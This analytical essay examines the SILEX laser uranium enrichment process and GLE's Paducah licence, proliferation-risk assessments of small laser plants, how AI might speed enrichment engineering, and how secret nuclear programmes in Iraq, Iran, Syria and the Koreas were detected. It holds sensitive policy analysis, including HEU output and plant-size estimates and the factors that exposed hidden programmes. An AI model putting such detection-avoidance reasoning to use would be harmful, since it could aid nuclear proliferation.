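Development has been expensive even without a plant. Global Laser Enrichment's *GLE Secures $98.9 Million Incentives Package from the Commonwealth of Kentucky* (2026) puts private spending on engineering, design, manufacturing and licensing at about $600 million. That is thirty times Kemp's lowest estimate for a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year. The comparison is loose, because GLE was preparing for an enormous plant and had to satisfy a regulator, but it suggests that a government seeking material for one bomb would find it much cheaper to copy the centrifuge than to develop a laser process from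 scratch.

### The Paducah plant

GLE submitted the main parts of its Paducah application in June 2025, and the NRC issued the licence about 17 months later, on 30 November 2026. The Wilmington review took more than twice as long.

The terms of the proposed licence are similar to those of 2012. The NRC's notice on it, *Global Laser Enrichment, LLC; Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility; Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), describes a plant on a 322-acre site that could operate for up to 40 years. The plant could enrich tails to the natural concentration of uranium-235 and natural uranium to as much as 8%.

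*NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years* (Mercer, 2026) gives the plant's licensed capacity as up to 6 million SWU a year, which could meet nearly half of American reactor operators' demand, based on the 12.7 million SWU they bought in 2025. On Holdren's figures, the same amount of work would produce roughly 1,100 significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium a year, although the licence forbids enrichment anywhere near that level.

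The reported cost is $1.76 billion, a figure also given in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Laser Enrichment to build a facility in Paducah* (2026). After GLE received the licence, Mercer and the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg both reported that the company had not yet made its final investment decision. Fakti.bg added that GLE still had work to do on scaling up the technology.

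According to WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah*, GLE started clearing the site in late November 2026 and plans to begin construction in 2027. Cameco, one of GLE's owners, has agreed to buy everything the plant enriches.

The market is much more favorable to new enrichment plants than it was in 2012. American waivers for imports of Russian uranium end on 1 January 2028, so reactor operators need other suppliers. The government is also paying for new capacity. The WISE Uranium Project reports that the Department of Energy announced $2.7 billion of enrichment orders in January 2026. One recipient was General Matter, which plans its own plant at Paducah. GLE's award from the department was much smaller, at up to $28.5 million.

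Even so, the schedule has slipped by two years. In 2024 the leaders of Silex Systems thought Paducah could begin commercial operations as early as 2028. By 2026 the target was 2030.

### Where the time went

SILEX took 29 years from the start of American funding in 1996 to reach a large-scale demonstration, and will take 34 to reach production if GLE keeps to its schedule. The total development time is longer because the inventors began work before that funding. The causes in the table are judgements based on the published history, and some of them overlapped.

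| Period | Approximate length | What happened | Main causes of the time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2006 | 10 years | American funding, its end, and a new backer | Engineering and finance |
| 2006 to 2012 | 6 years | Test Loop and first licence | Engineering and licensing |
| 2012 to early 2021 | 8.5 years | Plant on hold, owners leave | Market and finance |
| Early 2021 to 2025 | 4.5 years | Scale-up and demonstration | Engineering |
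| 2025 to 2030 (planned) | 5 years | Second licence, investment decision, construction | Licensing, finance and building |

The stall after 2012 looks like the largest delay with a clear cause, which was commercial. But higher uranium prices would not have produced a working plant in 2013, because GLE had yet to demonstrate the process at large scale. That took more than four years even after the new owners arrived. Without the stall, first production would move from 2030 to about 2021 or 2022, still some 25 years after the American funding began.

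Licensing delayed the plant less than the length of the reviews suggests. The two reviews took more than four and a half years in total, but GLE was developing its technology during the first and still refining it during the second. An instant licence in 2009 would probably not have brought the plant forward by three years.

The commercial and technical causes are also hard to separate completely. An investor in an unproven process has to worry about both whether it will work and what uranium will cost. If the Test Loop had shown by 2012 that an industrial-sized separator worked well, General Electric and Hitachi might have waited for prices to recover. The published explanations mention only markets and business priorities, but companies rarely express doubts publicly about technology they are trying to sell.

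### What AI could shorten

AI design help would most obviously speed up the engineering. A capable system might compare many designs in simulation, suggest which experiments to run and help work out why a prototype was performing badly. The periods in which engineering was a main cause of delay add up to about 20 years. This is an upper limit on the engineering time, because finance and licensing also took up part of those periods. If AI had halved the 20 years, SILEX would still have needed about 24 years. Removing them completely would have left more than 13 years, made up of the stall and the time from the demonstration to planned production.

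This calculation treats the market delay as fixed, which may underestimate how much time AI could save. Better engineering could have shortened that delay too, because a much cheaper process could have made money even when uranium prices were low, and a quicker demonstration might have kept the original owners in the project.

It may also be too optimistic, because some engineering work can't be done on a computer. Engineers have to build the lasers and separators, run them with real uranium gas long enough to find out what wears out or fails, and then rebuild them. AI could reduce the number of attempts, but each one would still take time. Accurate simulations also need good measurements, and few are available outside the company because the process is secret.

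Construction takes years even when the technology is familiar. The European consortium Urenco is planning a new plant at its American site, where its licence already covers more capacity than it expects to build. According to POWER, an energy trade magazine, construction will start in 2029 and the first centrifuges will begin production in 2032. GLE has also allowed about three years. Both projects are very large, so a small plant should take less time, but the comparison suggests that having a finished design would eliminate only part of the delay.

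### Why a weapons programme could be faster or slower

Most of the reasons for the stall after 2012 would not apply to a weapons programme. Unlike a commercial plant, it would not have to enrich uranium at a price that customers will pay, and cheap uranium on the world market would not make a government give up a bomb. It could also do without private investors and a public environmental review, and it could start with about a thousandth of Paducah's capacity.

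Urgency would also speed development. Nobody has given SILEX the priority that the Manhattan Project had, so its 34 years of development are a poor guide to how quickly a rich and determined state could do it, and would be an even poorer one if that state had AI that was good at engineering.

Other differences would slow a weapons programme. GLE could hire openly, buy from specialist suppliers and work with the American government's approval, while a secret programme would have to do without much of that. A weapons programme would also have to enrich uranium much further. GLE's first task at Paducah is only to bring tails back to natural concentration, and its licence allows enrichment only up to 8%, far below weapons grade. A successful demonstration for reactor fuel does not establish that the same equipment would work well at much higher enrichment.

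SILEX is also the laser enrichment project that got furthest. Governments and companies spent decades on others, none of which has led to a commercial plant, so 34 years is not the typical time for a laser method to succeed. A state starting today would have to choose a process without knowing whether it would end up like SILEX or like the earlier Los Alamos and Department of Energy processes. AI that identified dead ends early might save such a programme more time than AI that only sped up work on a process already known to be promising.

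## Technical assessments of SILEX as a proliferation risk

GLE promotes SILEX partly by promising a smaller plant that uses less electricity. Both features would also appeal to a government that wanted to enrich uranium in secret. Physicists, arms control specialists and the American regulator have disagreed since 2010 about how much laser enrichment would help such a government. Few of them have seen the design, which the US government classifies even though private researchers in Australia developed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* calls this the only known case of its kind. Most of the public debate therefore rests on company statements, a few models and comparisons with centrifuges.

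### Slakey and Cohen's cost-benefit case

In March 2010 *Nature* published "Stop Laser Enrichment" by Francis Slakey, a physicist at Georgetown University, and Linda Cohen, an economist at the University of California, Irvine. Slakey was also associate director of public affairs at the American Physical Society (APS), a professional body for physicists. In a longer version, Slakey and Cohen argue that a very small plant might escape notice in satellite images, and that one using very little power might give off no detectable heat. They cite a company statement that SILEX takes up 75% less space than a centrifuge plant. They add that centrifuge plants were already hard to find, as Iran's recently declared plant near Qom had shown.

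Slakey and Cohen set this risk against the benefit to the public, measured as savings on electricity bills. Fuel made up about 10% of the cost of nuclear electricity, and enrichment about half of that. If lasers halved the cost of enrichment and consumers received the whole saving, the average American household would save 66 cents a month. Under assumptions more favourable to lasers, with twice as much nuclear power and rising uranium prices, which increase the demand for enrichment, the saving reached $1.85. But the developers expected to win at most a quarter of the market within 15 years, which reduced the saving to no more than 45 cents a month.

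The small saving is believable. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also expected little benefit for consumers. His *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* explains that the most expensive supplier sets the market price of enrichment, so a cheaper producer can keep most of what it saves.

Household bills are too narrow a measure of public benefit because they leave out security of supply. The United States imports more than 70% of its enriched uranium, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* (2026), and the government is now paying for new plants partly for that reason. Slakey and Cohen also did not estimate how much likelier a secret weapons programme would become, so they showed that one benefit was small but not that the risk was larger.

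The evidence on efficiency in these assessments came from the developers, and the claim became stronger as people repeated it. A SILEX executive said in 2006 that the process might be 1.6 to 16 times as efficient as first-generation centrifuges. Physics Today's *APS questions new uranium enrichment technology* (2012) reported that Slakey told a congressional briefing it was up to 16 times more efficient than centrifuges, with no mention of the first generation. Centrifuges have improved a great deal since the first generation, so the advantage over modern ones should be much smaller.

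Supporters of SILEX argued that stopping it would achieve little, because someone else would develop laser enrichment anyway. A 2010 news article, which the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy (2011) attached to a letter to the State Department, reports an American official's warning that without a licence the rights would return to Australia, outside US control. Slakey and Cohen replied that enrichment methods had historically reached rogue states only after being proven on an industrial scale, so even a delay would help. Pakistan's history fits this pattern, since Khan's blueprints came from a commercial consortium. By their reasoning, most of the risk from SILEX is still to come, because nobody has yet run a commercial plant.

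### The petition and the regulator's answer

In November 2010 the American Physical Society petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to make every applicant for an enrichment or reprocessing licence assess the proliferation risks of its plant. This request was more modest than the *Nature* article's title, because it would not by itself have blocked any plant. The society had taken no position on SILEX. Its petition suggested questions for an assessment to answer, such as whether someone could build and run a similar plant undetected, and whether the plant needed unusual components whose purchase would reveal it.

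The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received 2,389 responses to the petition, most of them identical emails in support, and two letters against. Its commissioners approved the denial of the petition in May 2013, eight months after they had licensed GLE's plant at Wilmington. In the published decision, *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013), the NRC argued that a company lacks access to the intelligence needed to judge what foreign governments might do with a technology, so the NRC would learn little from its assessment. It left that judgement to the President, Congress and departments such as State. The NRC saw its own job as preventing secrets and nuclear material from leaving the plants it licensed, and thought its existing rules did this well enough.

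The State Department assessed SILEX in 1999, before the process was transferred from Australia, and the NRC relied on this to show that the government had already considered the risk. The government has never published that assessment. The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy understood that it found significant concerns if the technology spread widely, but thought the practical risk limited because SILEX was unlikely to succeed commercially. If this second-hand account is correct, the assessment was poor support for licensing a commercial plant, and it is even less reassuring now that GLE has cleared land at Paducah.

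The NRC also said it knew of no enrichment technology too small or too efficient to detect. The Wilmington plant would use about as much energy as a centrifuge plant and be only a third to a half smaller, with a main building of about 600,000 square feet. That size estimate is hard to reconcile with the 75% reduction that Slakey and Cohen took from the company.

Assessments of a commercial-size plant reveal little about the risk of secret plants, however, because nobody was worried that a government would hide a plant big enough to supply a large part of the American market. Acton had made this point in Physics Today the year before, noting that A. Q. Khan's plant of 3,000 centrifuges was less than a hundredth the size of modern commercial ones. He wanted a review to consider a laser plant scaled down in the same way.

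GE Hitachi, which then led the project, had commissioned its own review. A company representative told Physics Today that the review found no greater risk than from a centrifuge plant, and that the company considered the technology well beyond the abilities of the countries that wanted nuclear weapons. The company kept the review private, and it was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies. Acton says nobody else with detailed knowledge of the process had tried to analyse the question. The NRC's point that companies are badly placed to do this work also applies to this review. That point is a good argument for a government assessment, but the NRC used it to justify having no new assessment.

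The commissioners did instruct staff to review the rules periodically to make sure they could cope with technologies the agency had not licensed before (Bavol, 2013, *Staff Requirements*). Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the commission, thought the existing system was strong but wanted "a more comprehensive strategy" for assessing proliferation risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *NRC Nixes Bid for Proliferation Reviews*. None of this established whether SILEX would help a secret weapons programme.

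### Snyder's model

In 2016, Ryan Snyder, a physicist at Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security, published a model of a laser enrichment plant sized for a small weapons programme. Laser Focus World's *SILEX laser uranium enrichment technology may create new nuclear-proliferation risks* (2016) reports that the plant would produce 32.5 kg of HEU a year in a laboratory measuring 15 by 20 metres. The International Panel on Fissile Materials gives the enrichment level as 90%. At that level, the output is slightly more than one significant quantity a year. Snyder concluded that the laser plant could use less space and energy than a plant of similar output with almost any current centrifuge design.

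The model shows how small a plant could be if the process performs as Snyder assumed. He worked from the basic physics, and SILEX may not use exactly the mechanism he modelled. His most important assumptions are about how much each pass enriches the uranium, how much gas each unit can process, and how well and reliably the lasers work. If any of these is too optimistic, a plant would need more equipment and space. Outsiders cannot check them against the real process, which is why the International Panel on Fissile Materials wanted a public assessment by people with access to the design information.

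The unbuilt Wilmington plant provides a rough check on Snyder's floor area of 300 square metres. Wald's *Will Laser Enrichment Be the Future of Nuclear Fuel?* gives the plant's licensed capacity as 6 million SWU a year, or a little over 100 SWU per square metre of the main building. Snyder's plant would produce only about 22 SWU per square metre, based on Holdren's figure for the work needed per kilogram. The comparison suggests that 300 square metres is not unreasonably small if SILEX works as its developers hoped. It doesn't confirm the model, because large plants use space more efficiently and GLE's figure was a plan.

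Snyder has compared laser enrichment with centrifuges more carefully than some people who use his results. In slides for a 2021 presentation published by the National Academies, he wrote that laser enrichment would need less space than most centrifuge designs, but put a question mark next to Urenco, whose machines are among the most advanced. He wrote that the energy saving applied to "imagined designs".

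### Whether a state could make it work

Snyder's figures are for a working plant, which many well-funded teams have failed to build. According to Slakey and Cohen, more than 20 countries had tried laser enrichment over two decades without much success. Acton reports that the main American programme ended in 1999 after 27 years and more than $2 billion. According to The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?*, Iran, Iraq and South Korea all worked on laser enrichment in secret. None is known to have made enough HEU for a weapon this way. Many of these projects used other laser methods, so they are only indirect evidence about SILEX, but they suggest that a government starting its own laser programme would probably fail.

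Lyman found in a 2005 report for Los Alamos that SILEX could not yet produce significant amounts of HEU. This is more direct evidence. Laser Focus World contrasted his finding with a Greenpeace warning, a few months earlier, that the process could simplify enrichment and so encourage proliferation. Lyman had visited the developers, so his judgement carries more weight than an outside calculation, but it applies only to the process as it stood then.

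Kemp's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took on the kind of assessment that the NRC had declined to require. According to MIT, some commissioners had wanted a study first, while others had not wanted to delay the applicant. Kemp had already been alarmed by the coming licence. In an article excerpted in Loehrke and Cochran's *A Watershed Moment for Proliferation* (2012), he predicted that sensitive information would leak and that more states would take an interest in SILEX.

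Baldwin's 2016 MIT master's thesis, *Optimization and analysis of the laser isotope separation technique SILEX*, which Kemp co-supervised, was more sceptical about the technology. Baldwin concluded that SILEX does not separate isotopes quite as well as its proponents suggest, might be no cheaper than centrifuges, and would not be viable without better lasers. Baldwin also criticised both sides of the public debate as ill-informed.

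The finding about separation matters for Snyder's model because a process that enriches less on each pass needs more equipment. But Baldwin's thesis is also a public analysis of a classified process, so it can't settle the question either. The 2025 demonstration suggests that GLE now has lasers good enough for a large prototype. Outsiders can't learn from it how well the prototype separated the isotopes or how much it cost to run, and they would need to know both to choose between Snyder's assumptions and Baldwin's.

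It is also unclear whether SILEX can produce weapons-grade uranium. Snyder's model assumes that it can. Baldwin mentions scientists who claimed that the technology could not get beyond 50% uranium-235, and The National Interest raises the possibility that it would be too cumbersome for high enrichment. When a reporter asked Acton about this in 2010, he said, "We just don't know." GLE's plans would not resolve the question, because its licence only allows enrichment up to 8%. A process that worked only at low enrichment would still do much of the enrichment needed for a weapon, but a government would need a second method to reach weapons grade, and lasers would lose much of their appeal.

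Specialists also disagree about which equipment would be hardest to get. Snyder considers getting the lasers the main technical hurdle, while Slakey told the 2012 briefing that the lasers were easy to acquire and other equipment would be harder. They may be applying different standards, because a laser of the right general kind is easier to find than one that can run a plant for months. Robert Shaw, an export control specialist quoted by The National Interest, thought much of the equipment might be custom-made, in which case an order for it would be a warning sign.

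### What lasers add to centrifuges

A government that wants a secret enrichment plant can already choose centrifuges. According to Kemp, nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge. Lasers therefore add risk only to the extent that they offer advantages over centrifuges.

Scaling up the earlier estimate for a small centrifuge plant to match Snyder's output gives an area of roughly 420 to 630 square metres. His laser plant would be about half to 70% of that size. The NRC's comparison for Wilmington gives a similar proportion, half to two-thirds. The close match is partly coincidence because the two comparisons involve very different plants, but neither suggests a dramatic difference in size.

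| | Small centrifuge plant | Small laser plant |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area for 32.5 kg of 90% HEU a year | About 420 to 630 square metres (estimate) | 300 square metres (Snyder's model) |
| Average electricity use | About 70 to 105 kilowatts (estimate) | Probably less, if Snyder's assumptions hold |
| Development time | Two years on average for a simple home-grown design | 29 years for SILEX, from first American funding to large-scale demonstration |
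| Weapons-grade uranium | Pakistan made it for its first bomb | No public demonstration |
| Material fed into the plant | Uranium hexafluoride gas | Uranium hexafluoride gas |

The space saved by using lasers would make little difference to a government trying to hide a plant, since a hall of 300 square metres and one of 500 would both fit inside an ordinary warehouse. Wald expects the energy saving to be modest too, compared with the cut of more than 90% when centrifuges replaced diffusion.

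The Nuclear Threat Initiative makes the difference in size look much larger. In its 2026 assessment, it cites "a 2016 study", which is Snyder's, for the estimate that a plant smaller than a basketball court could produce roughly 30 kg a year. It compares that plant with commercial centrifuge plants, which often exceed tens of thousands of square metres. Those plants make fuel for power reactors, and most of the gap comes from their much greater output. Kemp's cafeteria-sized centrifuge plant would be a fairer comparison. The organisation does acknowledge that a secret laser programme would need highly specialised expertise and that many states would struggle to get the lasers.

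CSIS makes a similar argument without using Snyder's figures. It draws on public information about SILEX and on GLE's claims, and it calls for a comprehensive public assessment because much of the debate relies on outdated analyses. It considers the technology far beyond the reach of terrorist groups and worries more about technically capable states, naming Iran. It also notes that SILEX needs the same uranium gas as centrifuges. A secret programme would still have to obtain uranium and convert it to gas, and using lasers would not make those steps easier to hide.

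CSIS makes a more persuasive case about purchases than about size. Exporters tightly control some of the materials used in centrifuges, while lasers and optics have many civilian uses, so investigators might find it harder to recognise a laser programme from its purchases. This is a real advantage over advanced centrifuges, but a smaller one over Kemp's basic centrifuge, which he says needs no tightly controlled materials.

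Both assessments also warn that lasers could shorten breakout times. The National Interest suggested in 2013 that they might cut Iran's breakout time from a few months to a few weeks. Iran later reduced it to about 12 days using centrifuges alone. Fewer enrichment stages might save some time, but capacity and stockpiles would still matter more.

Snyder's concern about latent capability is harder to dismiss. He argues that ordinary laser research could bring more countries closer to being able to enrich uranium, without their doing anything that looks like nuclear work. Laser enrichment would most benefit a government that had a strong laser industry, was willing to wait through a long development programme, and had reason to think that others were watching for centrifuges. Few governments fit that description and also want a bomb. A less technically capable government that was already struggling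 to build centrifuges would probably find laser enrichment even harder.

A profitable plant at Paducah could change this assessment. It would prove that the process works, which would encourage others to try it, and it would train people who might take their knowledge elsewhere. Acton told the 2012 briefing that the challenge was to prevent leaks over the decades that a plant would operate. Kemp's warning about leaks has not yet been properly tested, because the 2012 licence never led to a plant.

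The same comparison with centrifuges applies to any enrichment process that AI might invent. A process whose only advantage was a smaller plant would add little to the risk. To add more, it would have to be easier to build, quicker to develop or harder to recognise from the purchases it required. AI could also make laser enrichment less difficult, but it would presumably also help with centrifuges, which would probably still be the easier choice.

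## Hidden nuclear programmes and what exposed them

Several governments have secretly built or tested ways of making fissile material. Outsiders often found out before a programme had produced enough for a weapon, but inspectors rarely discovered it without help. Much of the evidence came from informants, suspicious purchases and, in Iraq's case, a war. Large buildings were a less reliable clue than one might expect. Whether outsiders noticed a production method invented by AI would therefore depend partly on how many people knew about it and what they had to buy.

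### Iraq before 1991

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the fuel of its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After Israel bombed one of those reactors in 1981, Iraq began a secret enrichment programme. Its main method was electromagnetic separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms and the lighter ones follow a slightly tighter curve. The United States had used the method at Oak Ridge during the Second World War and then dropped it because it was so expensive. It needs large magnets and halls, and much electricity.

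By 1990 several thousand people were working on the programme. Iraq had started the first machines in an industrial plant at Tarmiya and was building a second plant elsewhere. It intended Tarmiya to produce about 15 kg of HEU a year, a little over half a significant quantity.

Inspectors missed all of this. They mostly checked declared material in declared buildings, and some of the secret research took place in other buildings at Tuwaitha, a site they visited. Western intelligence agencies knew that Iraq was interested in centrifuges but did not expect anyone to revive a method the United States had abandoned. Coalition aircraft bombed Tarmiya during the 1991 Gulf War before outsiders understood the site's purpose.

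After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to accept much more intrusive inspections. Even then, inspectors had help from an Iraqi defector who described the electromagnetic enrichment programme. They photographed trucks carrying the equipment in June 1991, and Iraq admitted the programme in July, about nine years after it began. The programme had made little more than a kilogram of low-enriched uranium and no weapons-grade material.

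Iraq had also planned a quicker route. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it prepared to extract HEU from the reactor fuel that the IAEA was already safeguarding. The war interrupted this work. Four years of unusually intrusive inspections did not reveal the plan, and outsiders learned of it only in August 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

Nobody knows when outsiders would have found the electromagnetic programme if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait. The plant at Tarmiya was having technical trouble, so it might have taken years to produce enough enriched uranium for a weapon. But the safeguards of the time had not detected the programme in nine years, and there is little reason to think they would have done so soon.

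### Iran, Syria and North Korea

Iran's centrifuge programme began with a search of the technical literature in 1985, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004). In 2001 Iran started building two enrichment plants at Natanz, the larger of which was meant to hold more than 50,000 centrifuges. An Iranian opposition group in exile revealed the site in August 2002, about a year after construction began and 17 years into the secret programme. The IAEA began asking questions, and Iran acknowledged the plants in February 2003.

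Inspectors then uncovered much of the rest. Iran first told them that its centrifuge programme had begun only in 1997 and had relied on published information, computer modelling and mechanical tests, without using any uranium. The IAEA's experts examined the machines and concluded that nobody could have made that much progress with those methods. By October 2003 Iran had admitted to buying drawings through an intermediary and to testing centrifuges with uranium gas.

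The experts' conclusion depended on how little a team could achieve in 2003 with published information and simulation. Capable AI could make a story like Iran's more believable, because it might let a team do more of the design work without experiments. Inspectors could still look for uranium from undeclared tests, using environmental samples that can pick up microscopic particles. The IAEA took about 300 of these samples in Iran and found uranium that did not match what Iran had declared. Some of it was highly enriched, although Iran said its own centrifuges had not enriched uranium above 1.2%. Iran attributed the contamination to imported parts, and the agency thought the evidence tended to support this for much of the material.

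Iran's next secret enrichment plant was exposed sooner, before it had any working centrifuges. In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building the plant at Fordow, near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about it a few days earlier and said that construction had begun in 2007. Western officials said their intelligence agencies had been following the project for some time. Natanz had given those agencies good reason to watch Iran closely, so Fordow is a poor guide to how quickly they would find a first secret plant in a country that nobody suspected.

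Syria took the plutonium route. According to American officials, it began building a reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001, with North Korean help. American analysts had seen the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was for. Photographs from inside it, which Israel reportedly obtained in 2007, showed a reactor. Israeli aircraft destroyed it that September, before it started operating. Syria would also have needed a reprocessing plant, and nobody has publicly identified one. IAEA inspectors first visited the site in 2008. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, which the Syrian government denied.

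Outsiders had early warning of North Korea's enrichment programme, but this did not stop it. North Korea obtained centrifuge technology from A. Q. Khan's network in the late 1990s and ordered aluminium tubes whose dimensions suggested they were for centrifuges. Montgomery calls the order a key piece of intelligence that could have constrained the programme if governments had handled it better. American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002. Within months, North Korea had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted plutonium production, and in 2006 it tested a plutonium weapon.

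Outsiders first saw a working North Korean enrichment plant in November 2010, when the government showed one to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos. His hosts said it had 2,000 centrifuges. The plant was at Yongbyon, which foreign governments had been watching by satellite for decades. It is still unknown how much HEU North Korea had made by then, at Yongbyon or elsewhere.

### Laser experiments in South Korea and Iran

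The known secret laser projects were much smaller. In early 2000, scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute enriched uranium with lasers, using a vapour of uranium atoms, an approach the US Department of Energy had once pursued. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), they produced 200 milligrams of uranium enriched to an average of 10.2% and up to 77%.

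The 77% result shows that lasers can enrich a minute amount of uranium to a high level. It does not resolve the doubts about whether SILEX can reach weapons grade, because SILEX is a different process. The Korean experiments were also far below production scale. The 200 milligrams contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of a significant quantity.

The experiments came to light mainly because South Korea accepted stronger safeguards under the Additional Protocol, which came into force in February 2004. The IAEA had asked to visit the institute's laser centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. Inspectors visited the centre in March 2004 but could not take samples. In August, in its first declaration under the protocol, the government disclosed the experiments and said it had discovered them only in June. By then, four years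 had passed since the enrichment and eleven since the institute's first related test with uranium.

By South Korea's account, about 14 scientists took part and only the institute's president had approved the work, as part of a broader project on separating isotopes of other elements. The scientists then stopped and dismantled the equipment. The IAEA called the failure to report the work a matter of serious concern but found no indication that it had continued. Nobody seems to have tried to turn the experiments into a production method, so they provide little evidence of whether South Korea could have done so. The institute kept developing lasers for other isotopes, which the agency noted could also be suitable for uranium. This is an example of the latent capability that worries Snyder.

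Environmental sampling exposed another South Korean experiment, though slowly. In 1997, samples from a research reactor site in Seoul contained two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium. The technique was still fairly new at such sites, so the IAEA was cautious about the result and did not raise it with South Korea until December 1999. More samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and the following March South Korea admitted that scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982. The traces had survived for 15 years, so sampling can reveal even a very small experiment long afterwards, provided that inspectors can get into the place where it was done.

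Iran's laser programme lasted longer and had more foreign help. Iran signed contracts with four foreign suppliers between 1975 and 1998. Experiments in Tehran in the early 1990s produced milligrams of enriched uranium. The highest average enrichment was 8%, and the peak was 13%. The equipment worked fairly well until the foreign scientists finished their work in 1994. After that, according to the IAEA, constant technical problems prevented any successful separation.

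Iran tried again at a pilot plant at Lashkar Ab'ad in December 2002 and January 2003. By its own account it reached an enrichment of only 0.8%, barely above the natural level. The IAEA's experts thought the complete system Iran had ordered could have produced HEU, but the supplier could not get export licences for some of the equipment. With the equipment it received, Iran could have made only gram quantities of HEU. This supports Kemp's view that export controls are still useful against methods other than centrifuges. Even the complete system might have failed, since Iran had struggled to run its earlier equipment once the foreign scientists left.

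The laser work became known during the investigation of Iran's centrifuges. The IAEA started asking about lasers in early 2003, and Iran denied any laser enrichment until October. It admitted the work after the agency's board demanded a full declaration and inspectors took samples at Lashkar Ab'ad. If Natanz had not been revealed, the laser programme might have stayed secret for longer.

Iraq also worked secretly on laser enrichment from 1981 to 1988. An IAEA inspection concluded that Iraq's skills, equipment and infrastructure were "totally inadequate" for any meaningful work on it, according to the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion.

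These cases show that a laser laboratory can stay hidden for years, but they are weaker evidence that a laser plant able to supply a weapon could. The South Korean scientists used 3.5 kg of natural uranium, while producing a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium takes about six tonnes. A government would have to obtain that uranium, process it and employ many more people, and any of these might attract attention.

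### What exposed the programmes

The dates in the table are approximate and refer to when the public or the IAEA learned of the work. Intelligence agencies sometimes knew earlier and kept quiet.

| Programme | Start | Exposure | Main means of exposure | Material made by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, electromagnetic enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | War, a defector, inspections | About a kilogram of low-enriched uranium |
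| Iran, centrifuges at Natanz | 1985; construction 2001 | 2002 | Exiled opposition group, then inspections | Uranium at up to 1.2%, by Iran's account |
| Iran, centrifuge plant at Fordow | 2007 or earlier | 2009 | Foreign intelligence | None at the site |
| Syria, reactor | 2001 | 2007 to 2008 | Photographs from inside | None known |
| North Korea, centrifuges | Late 1990s | Suspected 2002; plant seen 2010 | Purchases, then its own disclosure | HEU unknown; plutonium weapon tested in 2006 |
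| South Korea, plutonium separation | 1982 | 2004 | Environmental samples | Less than 40 milligrams, by its own estimate |
| South Korea, laser enrichment | 1993 | 2004 | Declaration under stronger safeguards | 200 milligrams |
| Iran, laser enrichment | 1993 | 2003 | Inspections after Natanz | Milligrams |

Outsiders found Iran's and Syria's projects before either had made a first significant quantity of nuclear material. Iraq's programme also fell short of that amount, but only because Iraq started a war for other reasons. The South Korean experiments posed no immediate danger. Outsiders probably discovered North Korea's enrichment effort early enough, but they could not agree on a response that stopped it, and North Korea had another source of material.

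Large facilities were not reliably easier to find. Iraq's plants were enormous and Syria's building was visible from space, but outsiders needed other information to work out what they were for. Argentina began secretly building a small gaseous diffusion plant in 1978. Although this method has the highest power demand for its size, the plant surprised American intelligence when Argentina announced it in 1983.

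People were often a better source of evidence than buildings. One defector helped to expose Iraq's magnets, another revealed its plan for the reactor fuel, and an exile group identified Iran's Natanz site. A large programme employs more people who might talk, so an AI system that replaced many of the scientists and engineers could remove some of the best sources. Fewer sources would be lost if the programme still needed builders, technicians, drivers and guards. South Korea's laser work, which involved about 14 scientists, is the closest case to a programme with very few insiders, and no informant is publicly known to have revealed it.

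Purchases have also helped investigators, but they can mislead. North Korea's purchases of aluminium tubes pointed to a real centrifuge programme. In 2002 American officials argued that Iraq was also buying such tubes for centrifuges, but after the invasion investigators concluded that they were for rockets. If AI found a production method that used ordinary industrial goods, governments would probably raise more false alarms, because many innocent companies would be buying the same goods.

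### The programmes nobody found

Every programme in the table eventually came to light, so the table is a poor guide to how often detection works. Suppose ten governments start secret programmes, and outsiders expose five within six years but never learn of the others. Historians would know of only those five and might conclude that detection always works within six years. The real record may be much less misleading, but nobody can use it to calculate what share of programmes outsiders find. Estimates of how long programmes stay hidden, or how often governments start them, have the same problem.

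There are reasons to doubt that many large programmes remain unknown. A government that wants to deter its enemies has to let them at least suspect that it has a weapon, and a nuclear test is hard to hide. But a government can keep the details secret for a long time. South Africa built six weapons, dismantled them and announced this in 1993. Others had suspected a weapons programme, but the government itself disclosed the size of the arsenal.

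The best evidence of what outsiders have missed comes from countries where they later got much better access. In Iraq, outsiders discovered in 1991 that they had badly underestimated the programme, and after 2003 that they had overestimated it. In 2004 South Korea disclosed unreported work with lasers and plutonium. That October, after the IAEA asked about published information, it also disclosed a chemical enrichment experiment from 1979 to 1981. Since the agency found so much unreported work in a country with little reputation for it, other countries may well have small undeclared experiments too, though this does not mean they have hidden production plants.

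### Iran since the 2025 strikes

Iran is now a test of how well outsiders can track nuclear material they had already found. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes Iran's other enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement on resuming inspections lasted from September to November 2025. American and Israeli forces attacked again from 28 February 2026.

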